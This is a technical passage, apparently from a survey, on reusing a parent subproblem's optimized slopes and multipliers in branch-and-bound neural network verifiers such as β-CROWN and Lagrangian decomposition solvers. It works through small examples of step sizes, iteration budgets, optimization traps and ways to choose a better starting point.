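The two Lagrangian decomposition solvers return the bound at the last ρ, so they depend more on the steps being small by the end of the run.

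### Smaller steps in branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues used different settings for single bounds, which started from a one-pass method, and for branch and bound. Both studies made the same changes:

| Setting | Single bounds | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|
| Supergradient step size | 0.01, falling to 0.0001 | 0.001, falling to 0.0001 |
| Proximal weight η | 10, rising to 500 | 100 throughout |
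| Proximal momentum | 0.3 | none |

De Palma and colleagues chose the smaller first step because the child's optimization starts from values inherited from its parent. The earlier paper gives no reason, and neither paper explains the changes to the proximal solver.

The smaller step limits how far a child can move from its parent. If a gradient keeps its sign and size, 160 supergradient iterations change a ρ by about 0.09, compared with 0.8 for the larger first step. In the example's active child of c, the best ρ_a is 0.25 away from the parent's value and the best ρ_c is 0.5 away, so a single run would not reach them. The limit may matter less on a real network, because the scale of ρ depends on the network's weights.

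The proximal solver updates ρ by the difference between the copies, divided by η. For the same difference, raising η from 10 to 100 makes the first update ten times smaller, matching the reduction in the supergradient step. The last updates are five times larger than they would be with η = 500.

This solver is less likely than Adam to move away from a good starting point. At the best ρ, the copies agree in an exact solution of the penalized inner problem, so ρ would not move. The published solver only approximates that solution, so ρ still moves somewhat. However, the size of its update depends on how much the copies disagree, whereas the size of Adam's first step does not.

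Dropping momentum probably matters less. With a coefficient of 0.3, momentum makes steps in a constant direction at most 1.43 times as long. It starts at 0 in every run, so it has no effect on the first update.

Neither study tested an inherited start with the larger step size, so the benefit of reducing it by a factor of ten is unmeasured. Both groups also compared step sizes for DSG+, the older supergradient method, when computing single bounds without starting from a parent. They found that a linear decrease worked better than constant or 1/t step sizes.

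α,β-CROWN now makes a similar reduction for its slopes. In 2021, Wang and colleagues used learning rates of 0.1 for α and 0.05 for β. According to MathWorks, the current defaults are 100 iterations at a rate of 0.1 for α before the first split, then 50 iterations per subproblem at 0.01 for α and 0.05 for β. auto_LiRPA, the underlying library, has a much higher default of 0.5 for α when used on its own.

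With a steady gradient, a slope can move by about 0.32 in 50 iterations at the current rate. The 2021 settings allowed 1.66 in 20 iterations, more than the range from 0 to 1. The two children of c show how a lower rate can slow a proof. Both start at slopes (0.25, 0.25) with a bound of −0.35. The active child needs slopes above 0.444 for a positive bound, and the inactive child needs slopes below 0.091. At a rate of 0.1, Adam proves each child in two updates. At 0.01, it takes 25 updates for the active child and 19 for the inactive one.

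The rate for β is still 0.05, so an inherited multiplier can move away from a good value. For example, the active child of a can start at β = 0.75, the matching value from the section on α,β-CROWN. Its bound is the root's formula with 1 − β in place of α₁, and this starting point is optimal. With the current rates, Adam's first update raises β to 0.80 and lowers α₂ to 0.24, and the bound drops from −0.35 to −0.444. Almost all of this drop comes from β. A new multiplier that starts at 0 may need the larger rate, but inherited ones already have values from the parent. The documented options provide only one rate for all β multipliers.

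Some configurations instead raise the learning rate during branch and bound. For the power-grid problem mentioned earlier, GenBaB's *ml4acopf/config.yaml* raises the rate for α from 0.2 before branch and bound to 0.5 during it. Early stopping requires 200 iterations without improvement, but the runs last only 50, so it never takes effect. A larger step may suit curved activation functions, where the best touching point can move far when a split shortens the interval.

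A line search tries a step and shortens it until the bound improves enough, so the step size need not be chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues suggest this for subproblems in which every unstable ReLU has been split. Only the multipliers β are then left to optimize, the bound is concave in them, and a line search can ensure convergence. Using a line search throughout the tree would take more computation, because every trial step requires another pass through the network and each subproblem in a batch may need a different step. At a kink, the bound may also fall along a supergradient, however short the step.

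### Keeping or resetting Adam's averages

α,β-CROWN has no documented option for passing on Adam's averages, so they probably start from 0 in each run. The same is probably true of the supergradient solver for Lagrangian decomposition.

The average v is worth keeping because it tracks the usual size of a parameter's gradients. Near the root's optimum, the gradient for each slope switches between 0.9 and −1.1 as the slopes cross the kink. If the parent has converged, m is close to 0 and v is about 0.99. A gradient of −0.1 is small by comparison, so an Adam run that keeps both averages barely moves.

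The table compares the options on two problems. The first is the unchanged root problem, started at its best slopes. It represents a child whose best values have not moved. The second is the active child of c, whose best slopes have moved from 0.25 to 0.5. All runs lower the learning rate by 2 percent per iteration.

| Adam's averages | First learning rate | Root's bound after one update | Updates to prove the active child of c |
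|---|---|---|---|
| Both reset | 0.1 | −0.530 | 2 |
| Both reset | 0.01 | −0.368 | 25 |
| Both kept | 0.1 | −0.352 | 8 |
| v kept, m reset | 0.1 | −0.368 | 3 |

Keeping both averages protects the good start best, but it slows the child that has to move, because m needs several updates to grow from 0. Keeping only v protects the start as well as the smaller learning rate does, and the child that has to move needs 3 updates instead of 25. But in a real network, a split can change the typical size of the gradients, and an old v would then give steps of the wrong length. Each update moves v only 0.1 percent of the way to the new squared gradient, so v would hardly adapt within 50 iterations.

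Inheriting m is riskier if the parent stopped early, because the parent's momentum cannot suit both children when their best slopes lie in opposite directions. Suppose the parent's slopes were still rising toward 0.25, with m = 0.9. Inheriting m helps the active child of c, whose best slopes are 0.5. In the inactive child, the best slopes are 0 and the gradient is −1.1, but the inherited m keeps raising the slopes for five updates.

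Accelerated gradient methods often reset the momentum whenever it moves the parameters against the current gradient. In the inactive child, this rule would reset m at the first update. But it suits smooth functions better than bounds with kinks. Near a kink, the gradient changes sign each time the parameters cross it, so the rule could trigger repeatedly and remove the averaging that dampens these oscillations.

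Keeping the averages also takes more memory and requires separate update counts. Storing two averages with each slope would triple the storage for slopes, to about 3.8 gigabytes for 100,000 subproblems of OVAL's Base network. The new split multiplier has no averages to inherit, so its count should start from 0. If it shared the parent's count, Adam would apply the wrong correction to averages that start at 0. The multiplier's first step would be about 0.7 times the learning rate after 50 earlier updates, and would approach 3.2 times the learning rate deep in the tree. Subproblems in one batch can come from different depths, so each would also need its own count.

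## How many iterations does an inherited start save?

The main experiments on Lagrangian decomposition and β-CROWN do not measure how many iterations an inherited start saves, because none compares the same optimizer with and without inherited values. Convergence theory gives only a wide range. If inheritance halves the distance to the best values, the standard bound on the number of iterations falls by three quarters, but a restarted method saves only one stage out of perhaps ten. In the example network, the inherited start saves steps in one child and adds the same number in the other.

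### What the distance to the best values implies

Take a bound that is concave in its parameters, such as q(ρ), and call the difference between the best bound and the current one the gap. Let R be the distance from the start to the nearest best point and G the length of the longest supergradient. A supergradient step of size h changes the squared distance to that point by at most

h²G² − 2h·gap.

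With h = ε/G², each step lowers the squared distance by at least ε²/G² for as long as the gap is above ε. The squared distance starts at R² and cannot become negative, so the gap must fall to ε within about

(R·G/ε)² steps.

Halving R cuts this number by three quarters. The step size does not depend on R, so the optimizer can use the same one from either start. Clipping slopes to [0, 1] does no harm, because it never moves a point farther from the best one.

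Piecewise-linear bounds allow a faster method. If such a bound has a maximum, it falls by at least some fixed rate μ per unit of distance from the nearest best point, so a small gap implies a small distance. Both q(ρ) over an input box and the bounds in the example are of this kind. A restarted method first aims for a gap of μR/2, which brings it within R/2 of a best point. By the formula above, this takes (2G/μ)² steps, whatever R is. The method then halves its step size and repeats from the best point it has found. To reach a gap of ε, it needs about

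(2G/μ)² · log₂(μR/ε) steps.

Every stage takes the same number of steps, and halving R removes one stage. If a cold start needs ten stages, halving R saves 10 percent of the steps.

Both results are worst-case guarantees, and actual runs can be much shorter. In the active child of c, the best bound is 0.1, so a gap below 0.1 proves the property. The squared distance to the best slopes is 0.125 from the parent's slopes and 0.5 from CROWN's, and G² is 4.42. The first formula gives about 55 steps from the parent's slopes and 221 from CROWN's. With the same step size, about 0.023, the optimizer needs 10 and 22. Inheritance saves a little over half the steps instead of three quarters, because the slopes move straight toward the best point and the number of steps grows with the distance, not with its square. The squared distance matters when the steps go back and forth across a kink and make little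 progress.

The guarantees also apply only loosely to real verifiers. They assume plain steps sized to the remaining distance, whereas α,β-CROWN and the supergradient solver use Adam with a preset schedule. In β-CROWN, slopes in different layers also multiply each other in the backward pass, so the bound is generally not concave in all the parameters together, and the distance to the best point is a less reliable guide to the number of iterations needed.

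A verifier also stops as soon as the bound is positive, so a child with a best bound of 0.5 needs far less precision than one with a best bound of 0.01. No number of iterations can verify a child whose best bound is negative, but a better start can still give that child a higher bound and its own children better starting values.

### Counting steps in both children

This example uses plain supergradient steps with a step size of 0.1, which are easy to follow by hand. In the active child of c, each step raises both slopes by 0.09 until they pass 0.5. In the inactive child, each step lowers them by 0.11. The new multiplier β starts at 0 and stays there because its gradient is negative in both children and the optimizer clips negative values of β to 0. The table lists the bound after each step, up to the first positive bound.

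| Child | Starting slopes | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Parent's, (0.25, 0.25) | −0.350 | −0.188 | −0.026 | 0.056 | | |
| Active | CROWN's, (0, 0) | −0.800 | −0.638 | −0.476 | −0.314 | −0.152 | 0.010 |
| Inactive | Parent's, (0.25, 0.25) | −0.350 | −0.108 | 0.134 | | | |
| Inactive | CROWN's, (0, 0) | 0.200 | | | | | |

Starting from the parent's slopes reduces the active child's optimization from 5 steps to 3 but increases the inactive child's from 0 to 2. The verifier therefore takes 5 steps in total with or without the inherited slopes. Measuring only the active child would show a saving of 40 percent.

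The two starting points tie because the children need opposite changes. The active child needs slopes above 0.444 and the inactive child needs slopes below 0.091, so moving a common starting value toward one limit moves it away from the other. Any equal pair of slopes between these limits leads to a total of 4 or 5 steps, so the parent's optimization saves no steps here.

An inherited start should usually help more in a large network, because a single split probably leaves most of the best values close to where they were. Suppose that a cold start puts 3,000 slopes at a distance of 0.3 each from their best values. Suppose also that the parent's slopes are fully optimized, and that the split moves the best values of only 30 of them, again by 0.3 each. The inherited start is then ten times closer than the cold one. The standard guarantee falls to a hundredth of its cold-start value, and a restarted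 method saves between three and four stages. These figures depend on how many values the split moves and how far. A verifier could record both, but the published results do not include them.

### Iteration budgets at the root and below it

Developers publish how many iterations their verifiers run. If an inherited start saves work, one might expect them to allow fewer iterations for children than for the root.

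| Verifier and setting | Before the first split | Per subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian decomposition, proximal | 100 | 100 |
| Lagrangian decomposition, supergradient | 160 | 160 |
| β-CROWN in 2021 | 20 | 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, current defaults | 100 | 50 |
| α,β-CROWN, power-grid problem | 200 | 50 |
| α,β-CROWN, ACAS Xu | 10 | 10 |

Each of the first three rows repeats one number because Bunel and colleagues, De Palma and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues do not give a separate count for the root. The power-grid settings come from GenBaB. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and MathWorks reproduces the tool developers' settings for them. Those settings also select one-pass CROWN as the bounding method. According to MathWorks, that option applies to input splits, so a run that splits the input box may not use the ten iterations at all.

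In two of the six rows, children get half or a quarter as many iterations as the root. These ratios don't measure what inheritance saves, because a developer could sensibly give each child fewer iterations than the root even if it inherited nothing from its parent. The root is optimized once, while the budget for children applies to every subproblem in the tree. In a search with 100,000 subproblems at 50 iterations each, the 100 iterations at the root make up 0.002 percent of the total.

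The root may also have more to optimize than its children. In the 2021 version of β-CROWN, the first run tuned the slopes behind the intermediate bounds as well as those for the final bound. Children kept nearly all of those intermediate bounds, so they had less to optimize. The current defaults also give a child's slopes a lower learning rate, so 50 iterations in a child move the slopes much less than half as far as 100 iterations at the root.

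The Lagrangian decomposition studies also allow a comparison between bounds computed inside the tree and bounds computed without a parent. For single bounds, De Palma and colleagues tested several budgets and limited one version of Gurobi to the time that 400 proximal iterations took. Inside branch and bound, they used 100 iterations, possibly only because a verifier that can split again doesn't need each bound to be as tight as possible.

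The counts do not translate directly into time, either. Saving ten proximal iterations is worth about as much as saving 16 supergradient iterations.

### Experiments that change more than the start

De Palma and colleagues connect only one result with inheritance, the difference between WK + CROWN and the iterative solvers. But that comparison removes both the optimizer and the inheritance, so it doesn't isolate the effect of inheritance. A run that started the supergradient solver from CROWN in every child and still gave it 160 iterations would do so, but it is missing.

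A simpler explanation could also account for at least part of the difference. The effect of a looser bound compounds inside a tree, because every subproblem that stays undecided produces two more. If looser bounds require two additional splits on every path, the tree becomes four times as large. On the Base network, WK + CROWN went through 4.4 times as many subproblems as the proximal solver, even though two thirds of its runs hit the time limit. A modest difference in tightness could produce a gap of this size without inheritance.

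Wang and colleagues tested the parts of β-CROWN by switching them off. On Base, the verifier took an average of 118 seconds when it optimized both α and β, and about 163 seconds when it optimized only one of them. This comparison, too, changes two things at once, because a parameter that the verifier does not optimize has no tuned value to pass on. The test also varied whether the verifier tuned the intermediate bounds jointly with the final one, but it did not include a run that kept the optimization and reset the values in each child.

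Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison by timing their interior-point solver from scratch and with a warm start. On one representative case, the warm start made each solve two to five times faster over the first five rounds of branching. They measured time rather than iterations, and their timings include the solver's faster matrix update after a split. Their solver was also searching for counterexamples, so the result is weak evidence about slopes or multipliers. Bosman and colleagues also compared cold and warm runs, but they carried a tree from one query to another.

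Learned starting values raise the same measurement problem. A trained model could predict ρ or α from the network, the input region and the splits. The graph neural network that De Palma and colleagues retrained for their tests uses dual information to choose splits, not to predict starting values. Predicted values would be most useful at the root, where there is no parent. In a child, they would have to improve on the parent's values by enough to save more time than the prediction takes. Iteration counts alone would not show whether they do, since the learned simplex bases of Parker and colleagues reduced running time by a much smaller percentage than they reduced pivots.

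### Updates add up along a path

Comparing one child's run with one cold run also leaves out the updates that accumulate over generations. With 20 iterations per subproblem, a subproblem at depth 10 passes on values that have had 200 updates since the root's run ended. The total is 500 with the current default of 50 iterations and 1,000 with 100 proximal iterations.

This may explain why fairly small budgets work. Wang and colleagues write that Lagrangian decomposition typically needs hundreds of iterations to get close to the LP's solution. A single run of 100 proximal iterations would then often stop too early, but three or four generations together provide several hundred updates. Cutting a child's budget also does less harm than cutting the budget of a cold run. If the verifier runs 10 iterations per subproblem instead of 20, the values at depth 10 have still had 100 updates, in addition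 to the root's.

To match these counts with cold starts, a verifier would have to repeat the iterations of every ancestor in each subproblem. A complete tree of depth 10 has 2,047 subproblems, including the root. At 20 iterations each, inheritance takes 40,940 iterations in total. If every subproblem started cold and ran 20 iterations for itself and 20 for each of its ancestors, the total would be 409,620, about ten times as many.

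A factor of ten is an upper limit for this tree, because it assumes that all the earlier updates remain useful. In the example, the root's updates raise the slopes from 0 to 0.25, which helps the active child of c, but the inactive child has to undo the change. The learning rate also restarts in each child, so 200 updates over ten runs are not the same as one run of 200, even when the best values don't change.

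The parameters also differ in how many updates they have received. By the end of a run at depth 10, the multiplier for the first split has had 200 updates, the one for the third split 160, and the newest only 20. The slope of an unsplit neuron has had all 200 plus those from the root. A small iteration budget therefore affects recent multipliers the most.

Inheritance should matter more on hard properties, whose trees are deeper. β-CROWN averaged about 208,000 branches on Base. A tree of that size has at least one path with 17 or more splits, and at 20 iterations per split, that path takes at least 340 updates after the root. On Deep, the average was 41 branches, and a tree of that size can be only five splits deep. An experiment on easy properties could therefore find almost no benefit from inheritance even if it helps on hard ones.

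### When fewer iterations save time

A better start shortens a child's run only if the verifier lowers the iteration budget or stops working on subproblems it has already proved. If the verifier always runs 50 iterations, a child whose bound becomes positive after 3 takes as long as one whose bound becomes positive after 49. The better start may still produce a higher bound by the end, which saves time later if it makes further splits unnecessary.

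Stopping early saves iterations on only about half of the subproblems. In a completed proof, every subproblem is either proved or split into two, so there is one more proved subproblem than split subproblems. The split ones never reach a positive bound, so they normally use the full iteration budget, whatever values they start from. An inherited start can save far more if it lets the verifier prove a subproblem it would otherwise have split, because the verifier then skips the whole subtree below it.

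Batching is another obstacle to saving iterations. For Base, Wang and colleagues took 1,024 subproblems at a time and bounded their 2,048 children together. Suppose that 1 percent of children, spread at random, were impossible to prove within the budget. The chance that a batch contained none of them would be about one in a billion, so if the whole batch kept running until every child was proved, it would almost always use the full budget.

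For the two children of c, the saving depends on how the verifier handles finished subproblems. If both children stay in the batch until the slower one finishes, the inherited start takes three rounds and CROWN's start takes five, a saving of 40 percent. If each child leaves as soon as its bound is positive, each start takes five child-iterations in total, so the inherited start saves nothing.

α,β-CROWN has an option for removing proved subproblems during a run, which GenBaB switches off for the power-grid problem. Removing them does not always save time in proportion. A graphics processor that is only partly busy may need almost as long for half a batch as for a full one. The verifier would have to refill the empty places with other subproblems, which would then be at a different point in their learning-rate schedules.

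The time an inherited start can save also depends on how much of the total time the iterations take. In the BaBSR experiments by De Palma and colleagues, the proximal solver ran 100 iterations and processed about 206 subproblems per second on Base, while WK + CROWN computed its bounds in one pass and processed about 300. Removing the iterations thus saved only about a third of the time per subproblem on Base and about half on Deep. The rest presumably went largely into the intermediate bounds, which this version recomputed after every split. In that setting, even an inherited start that needed no iterations could not have saved much more time per subproblem. A verifier that freezes the intermediate bounds spends a larger share of its time on iterations, so an inherited start can save a larger share of the total.

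BaDNB instead raises its iteration count during the search. It decides when to do so by measuring how much a longer run would tighten the bound on the first subproblem at depth 4, so that the estimate reflects the effect of splits. On the Wide network, the longer runs saved time even though every child already started from its parent's multipliers.

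## When do inherited values mislead the optimizer, and what can be done?

Inherited values can harm the optimizer in two ways. They can start it farther from the best bound than a cold start would, so that it needs more iterations, or they can start it at a point from which it never reaches the best bound. In Lagrangian decomposition, only the first can happen, provided the solver chooses its step sizes well. In β-CROWN, both can happen once the network has two or more hidden layers, even if the verifier freezes the intermediate bounds.

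Wang and colleagues document two of the mechanisms below, the non-convexity of jointly optimized intermediate bounds and the growth of multipliers in children that contain no inputs. The other mechanisms follow from their formulas, but their experiments don't measure how often these occur.

### A trap with frozen intermediate bounds

The decomposition dual q(ρ) is concave, so it has no local maximum below the best bound. A supergradient method with suitably shrinking steps approaches the best bound from any starting point. The bound in the running example is also concave in the slopes. That network has only one hidden layer, so the output coefficients A are constants, and for each input the bound is linear in α and β.

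For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues state concavity only in β, with the slopes α held fixed. They also prove that the best α and β together reach the optimum of the triangle LP. But the proof constructs the slopes and multipliers from an optimal LP solution, so it shows that good values exist, not that gradient steps will find them.

A network with one input and two hidden layers shows the difference:

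f = ReLU(d) − 0.5x + 0.2,  d = ReLU(x) − 0.2,  x in [−1, 1].

Always-active neurons can carry the term −0.5x to the output. The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.2. Let α₁ be the slope for the inner ReLU and α₂ the slope for the outer one. The backward pass multiplies them, and the bound is

−|α₁α₂ − 0.5| − 0.2α₂ + 0.2.

At α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.5, the bound is 0.1, which is also the LP optimum. At (0, 0) it is −0.3, and the optimizer cannot leave. The gradient for α₁ is α₂, which is 0, so α₁ does not move. The gradient for α₂ is α₁ − 0.2, which is negative, so the update pushes α₂ below 0 and clipping returns it to 0. Raising α₂ would improve the bound only if α₁ were already above 0.2.

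A child can easily inherit this start from its parent. Suppose the relaxation of some other neuron gave the parent a term of +0.5x, and the split turned it into −0.5x. In the parent, raising either slope lowers the bound, so the optimizer drives both to 0. These values are best for the parent, but the child's optimizer can get stuck at them.

In Lagrangian decomposition, the solver does not get stuck at the same point. Each multiplier ρ is the negative of the weight that the backward pass places on the neuron's input, so both multipliers are 0 and the bound is again −0.3. If the solver lowers both by t, the bound rises to −0.3 + 0.8t, until it reaches 0.1 at t = 0.5. The two multipliers are separate variables, whereas in β-CROWN the weight on the inner neuron is the product of two slopes.

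We don't know how often real networks contain such traps. Complete traps are probably rarer than in this small example, because a neuron usually feeds many others, and its output coefficient is 0 only if all those paths are closed or cancel out. Near-traps, where a small α₂ leaves α₁ with a very small gradient, may matter less with Adam, because Adam's first step is nearly the same size for small and large gradients.

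### Jointly optimized intermediate bounds

The starting point can matter in another way if the optimizer also tunes the slopes behind the limits l and u, because this joint problem is non-convex, according to Wang and colleagues.

One source of local optima is the sharing of slopes. Suppose that two neurons in a layer both have an output coefficient of −1 and a lower limit of −1. To save memory, the verifier computes both upper limits with the same slope α′, which makes them 3α′ and 2(1 − α′). The upper line of each neuron adds the constant −u/(u + 1) to the bound. If nothing else depends on α′, the total is:

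| Shared slope α′ | Upper limits | Sum of the two constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 2 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 1 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 3 and 0 | −0.75 |

Gradient steps from α′ = 0.4 lead to 0, where the bound is better, but steps from 0.6 lead to 1, and more iterations won't help. If the best α′ was near 1 for the parent but is 0 for the child, starting from the parent's value leads the optimizer to 1 instead of 0.

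In the published β-CROWN experiments, this affects the root more than its children, because the verifier froze nearly all limits before the first split. The local optimum that the root reaches then fixes the relaxation for the whole tree. MN-BaB is more susceptible further down the tree, because it reoptimizes the limits of later layers in each subproblem and shares parameters within a layer.

Poor limits can hurt verification far more than poor slopes in the final pass, because no later choice of α or β can make up for them within the same relaxation. Wang and colleagues solved the triangle LP for 200 images with several sets of limits. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the LP verified 3.5 percent of the images with CROWN's limits and 14 percent with optimized ones, but on six CIFAR-10 networks the difference was at most 1 percentage point.

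Joint optimization also cut the average complete verification time on the harder OVAL networks, from 140 to 118 seconds on Base and from 91 to 78 on Wide. On Deep, the time rose slightly, from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds. These runs don't show whether a different starting point would have led to better limits.

### Slopes the parent did not use

When a neuron's output coefficient A is negative, CROWN uses the upper line, so the slope α has no effect on the bound and receives no gradient. The optimizer still stores α and passes it to the children. If A becomes positive in a child, the backward pass uses a slope that the optimizer hasn't tuned for this case.

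The same point follows from the conversion between slopes and LP multipliers in Wang and colleagues' appendix. A slope corresponds to γ/(μ + γ), where μ and γ are the multipliers of the triangle's two lower edges. When A is negative, both multipliers are 0 and the fraction is undefined, so even a perfectly optimized parent has no correct slope to pass on for these neurons.

The loss starts small because both lines contribute a weight proportional to A, so the bound does not jump when A crosses 0. If A reaches 0.4 and the neuron's upper limit is 1, a slope of 0 instead of 1 lowers the bound by at most 0.4 at inputs where the neuron is positive. With a steady gradient and a learning rate of 0.1, Adam still needs 12 updates to move a slope from 0 to 1. At α,β-CROWN's current rate for children, the correction takes four generations.

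Inheritance does not always cause this. A slope that the verifier has not used since the root still has the value CROWN's rule gave it, which a cold start would also set if the limits have not changed. The inherited value is worse than a cold start's only if an ancestor tuned the slope for a different problem, A then turned negative for some generations, and the old value no longer suits the neuron when A turns positive again.

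### Splits in late layers

Splitting a neuron in a later layer changes the output coefficients of every earlier neuron that feeds into it, but a split in the first hidden layer changes no output coefficient because the backward pass reaches that layer last.

Take a neuron in the second hidden layer with A = −1 and limits of −1 and 1. In the parent, its upper line puts a weight of −0.5 on its input. In the active child the weight is −1, and in the inactive child it is 0, both with the new β at 0. Now take a first-layer neuron that feeds into this one with weight 1 and has a total coefficient of 0.7 from its other connections:

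| Subproblem | Coefficient of the first-layer neuron | Role of its inherited slope |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.2 | tuned |
| Active child | −0.3 | unused |
| Inactive child | 0.7 | counts 3.5 times as much |

A positive β moves the coefficient even farther from 0.2 in both children, so no admissible β restores it. If the split neuron's A is positive, the matching β from the section on α,β-CROWN leaves every earlier coefficient unchanged, at least for the first pass. Starting at β = 0 changes the earlier coefficients even when A is positive.

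How far the change spreads depends on the architecture. OVAL's Base network has two convolutional layers with 2,048 and 1,024 ReLUs, followed by a fully connected layer with 100. A split in this last hidden layer can change all 1,024 coefficients in the layer before it and, through them, all 2,048 in the first. A neuron in the second convolutional layer takes input from a 4 × 4 patch across 8 channels, so a split there directly changes at most 128 coefficients in the first. If most splits are in the last hidden layer, it is harder to assume that a split leaves almost all of the best values unchanged.

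Many of these changes may be too small to matter, since a single split neuron contributes only one term to each earlier coefficient. A verifier could check this during a run by counting the coefficients that change sign between the parent's last pass and the child's first. This would add almost no computation, because both passes compute the coefficients anyway.

### Tighter limits for other neurons

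The parent's optimizer tuned its slopes for particular upper lines. If the verifier then tightens l or u for a neuron it did not split, that neuron's upper line changes and the inherited slopes no longer balance it.

Suppose that a verifier raises the lower limit of c in the running example from −1 to −0.25 but leaves the input box alone. The upper line changes from 0.5·c + 0.5 to 0.8·c + 0.2, and the bound becomes

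−|α₁ + α₂ − 0.8| − |α₁ − α₂| − 0.1(α₁ + α₂).

The best bound rises from −0.35 to −0.08, at slopes (0.4, 0.4), but the inherited slopes (0.25, 0.25) still give −0.35. With the inherited slopes, the minimum is at x₁ = 1, where the old and new upper lines both meet the ReLU, so the tighter line doesn't improve the bound until the slopes change. The inherited slopes are no longer optimal, but they are still a better start than CROWN's default slopes of 0, which would give −0.8.

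*Clip and Verify* changes limits in this way throughout the search. According to the α,β-CROWN Team at UIUC, one of its methods, complete clipping, tightens the limits of selected neurons with a linear constraint from a split or from the property itself. For each limit, the method exactly solves a dual problem with a single multiplier, about 880 times faster than Gurobi. Because an exact solution doesn't depend on a starting value, this step doesn't need one from the parent and avoids the risk of a bad start.

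The optimizer still has to adjust the slopes for the final bound. That work seems worthwhile where the tighter limits remove many subproblems, and on one control benchmark clipping removed up to 96 percent of them. Freezing the limits keeps the slopes from going stale this way, but it loses the tighter relaxation.

### Children that contain no inputs

Splits can contradict one another. In the running example, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 together require x₁ ≥ 0.1, so a child that also fixes c as inactive contains no inputs. Its dual has no maximum. Setting the split multipliers to

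β_a = β_b = 1 + t,  β_c = 2t

cancels both input coefficients and gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.2t, which grows without limit as t grows.

A verifier discards the child as soon as its bound is positive, so it doesn't need to keep optimizing as the multipliers grow toward infinity. Wang and colleagues warn that the optimizer may stop before the bound becomes positive. The child then stays in the search and produces more children, which wastes time but cannot make the result unsound.

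Resetting large multipliers in a child without inputs would undo useful progress, even though they can look like a sign that the optimizer has gone wrong. Suppose other parts of a larger network lowered the bound given above by 1.2. It would then become positive only when t exceeds 5 and β_c exceeds 10. With a steady gradient, 50 iterations at α,β-CROWN's current learning rate of 0.05 raise a multiplier by about 1.6. Zhou and colleagues used 20 iterations at a learning rate of 0.02 in one set of experiments, which would raise it by only about 0.33.

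Empty subproblems are one of the clearer cases in favor of inheritance. Every descendant of an empty subproblem is also empty and needs the same growth in β_c, so with inherited multipliers β_c could pass 10 after seven generations at the current settings. If each child restarted from β = 0 with the same budget, no run would reach 10, and only further splits with contradictions that are easier to detect could end the search in that branch.

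A larger learning rate for multipliers that keep rising would let them reach large values in fewer steps, but it would also make overshooting more likely in children that contain inputs. Large multipliers alone don't show that a child is empty, because a child with inputs can also need a large β if its constraints leave only a thin region.

### Errors from a parent that stopped early

If the parent's optimization is unfinished, both children inherit its error, but the error does not always hurt both. In the running example, the best sum α₁ + α₂ is higher for the active child of c than for the parent, and lower for the inactive child. If the parent's sum is too low, the active child therefore starts farther from its best values and the inactive child starts closer. An error in the difference α₁ − α₂ hurts both children, because the best difference is 0 for both.

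Suppose the parent stopped at slopes (0.5, 0), whose sum is right but whose difference is wrong. Both children of c then start with a bound of −0.85. CROWN's default slopes would start the active child at −0.8 and the inactive child at 0.2, which is enough to verify the inactive child. The parent's slopes may still be useful in a large network, where one badly tuned pair is a small fraction of all the slopes.

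By default, auto_LiRPA saves no values during the first half of an optimization run, so a parent can pass its children worse values than it started with.

### Choosing a better start

The simplest remedy is to evaluate both the inherited start and CROWN's start, and keep the one with the higher bound. This takes about one extra backward pass per child, or 2 percent of a 50-iteration budget and 5 percent of a 20-iteration budget. It also finds the children that a cold start proves immediately. However, the start with the higher first bound can be the worse one to optimize from. In the trap from the beginning of this section, the inherited slopes give −0.3 and CROWN's slopes (1, 1) give −0.5, so the verifier would keep the trapped start.

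Two other remedies do better there. One averages the inherited slopes with CROWN's. The other resets only the inherited slopes that had no effect in the parent's last pass because A was zero or negative. In the trap, α₂ = 0 makes the inner neuron's coefficient 0, so the verifier resets α₁ to CROWN's value of 1. The table's results are for Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 that falls by 2 percent per iteration.

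| Start | Slopes (α₁, α₂) | First bound | Updates to a positive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | (0, 0) | −0.30 | never |
| CROWN's rule | (1, 1) | −0.50 | 3 |
| Average of the two | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.15 | 2 |
| Inherited, unused slope reset | (1, 0) | −0.30 | 4 |

Resetting unused slopes is the safest of these changes. It leaves the parent's bound unchanged, since those slopes had no effect on it, and changes the child's first bound only where a coefficient has turned positive. Marking the unused slopes takes one bit per neuron, or about 400 bytes for Base, which is a small fraction of the space the slopes take. But the CROWN value that replaces an unused slope may be no better than the old one, and the reset cannot help if both are 0. The learning rate also matters, because at the current rate of 0.01 the reset start in the table would end its first 50 iterations at −0.05 and need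 a second generation.

When the bound is concave, the average start gives a bound at least as good as the average of the two bounds, and it can be better than both if the best values lie between them. With multiplied slopes this is not guaranteed, although the average happens to work well in the trap. A verifier could also average with the root's optimized slopes, which requires storing only one set for the whole tree. Averaging β with 0 is riskier because the inherited multipliers may be holding earlier split neurons at their matching weights, and reducing them can lower the first bound sharply.

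Resetting tuned slopes requires more caution than resetting unused ones. After a late split, the verifier could reset every slope whose coefficient has changed by more than some factor, but in a fully connected network this might reset nearly all the slopes and amount to a cold start. A changed limit is also a weak reason to reset a slope. In the example with c's tighter limit, the old slopes were still much better than CROWN's.

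### Acting when a bound stalls

A verifier can also keep the parent's bound as a floor for the child's. De Palma and colleagues describe branch and bound as relying on a child's bound being at least as tight as its parent's, and taking the larger of the two ensures this with one comparison. The floor alone never proves a child, because the verifier split the parent when its bound was not positive, and a child that only matches that bound remains undecided. The floor improves the reported result if the search ends early, because the overall bound is the lowest among the remaining subproblems, and it can also affect which subproblem the verifier picks next. The floor helps the grandchildren only if the verifier also restores the parent's parameters.

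More iterations help if the optimizer is slow, but not if it is trapped. BaDNB raises its iteration count during the search. A later verifier by De Palma and colleagues, which combines the OVAL framework with β-CROWN, also adjusts the count dynamically. That adjustment depends on how long bounding takes, so it does not detect bad starts.

α,β-CROWN's early stopping does the opposite by ending a run after 10 iterations without improvement. A verifier could use the same signal to restart the child once from CROWN's slopes instead of giving up. Only stalled children would pay for the second run, and three updates would be enough to prove the child in the trap. Many restarts would be wasted, however. Some children stall because they are already at their best bound, for example when the LP solution for the split neuron lies on the ReLU's graph.

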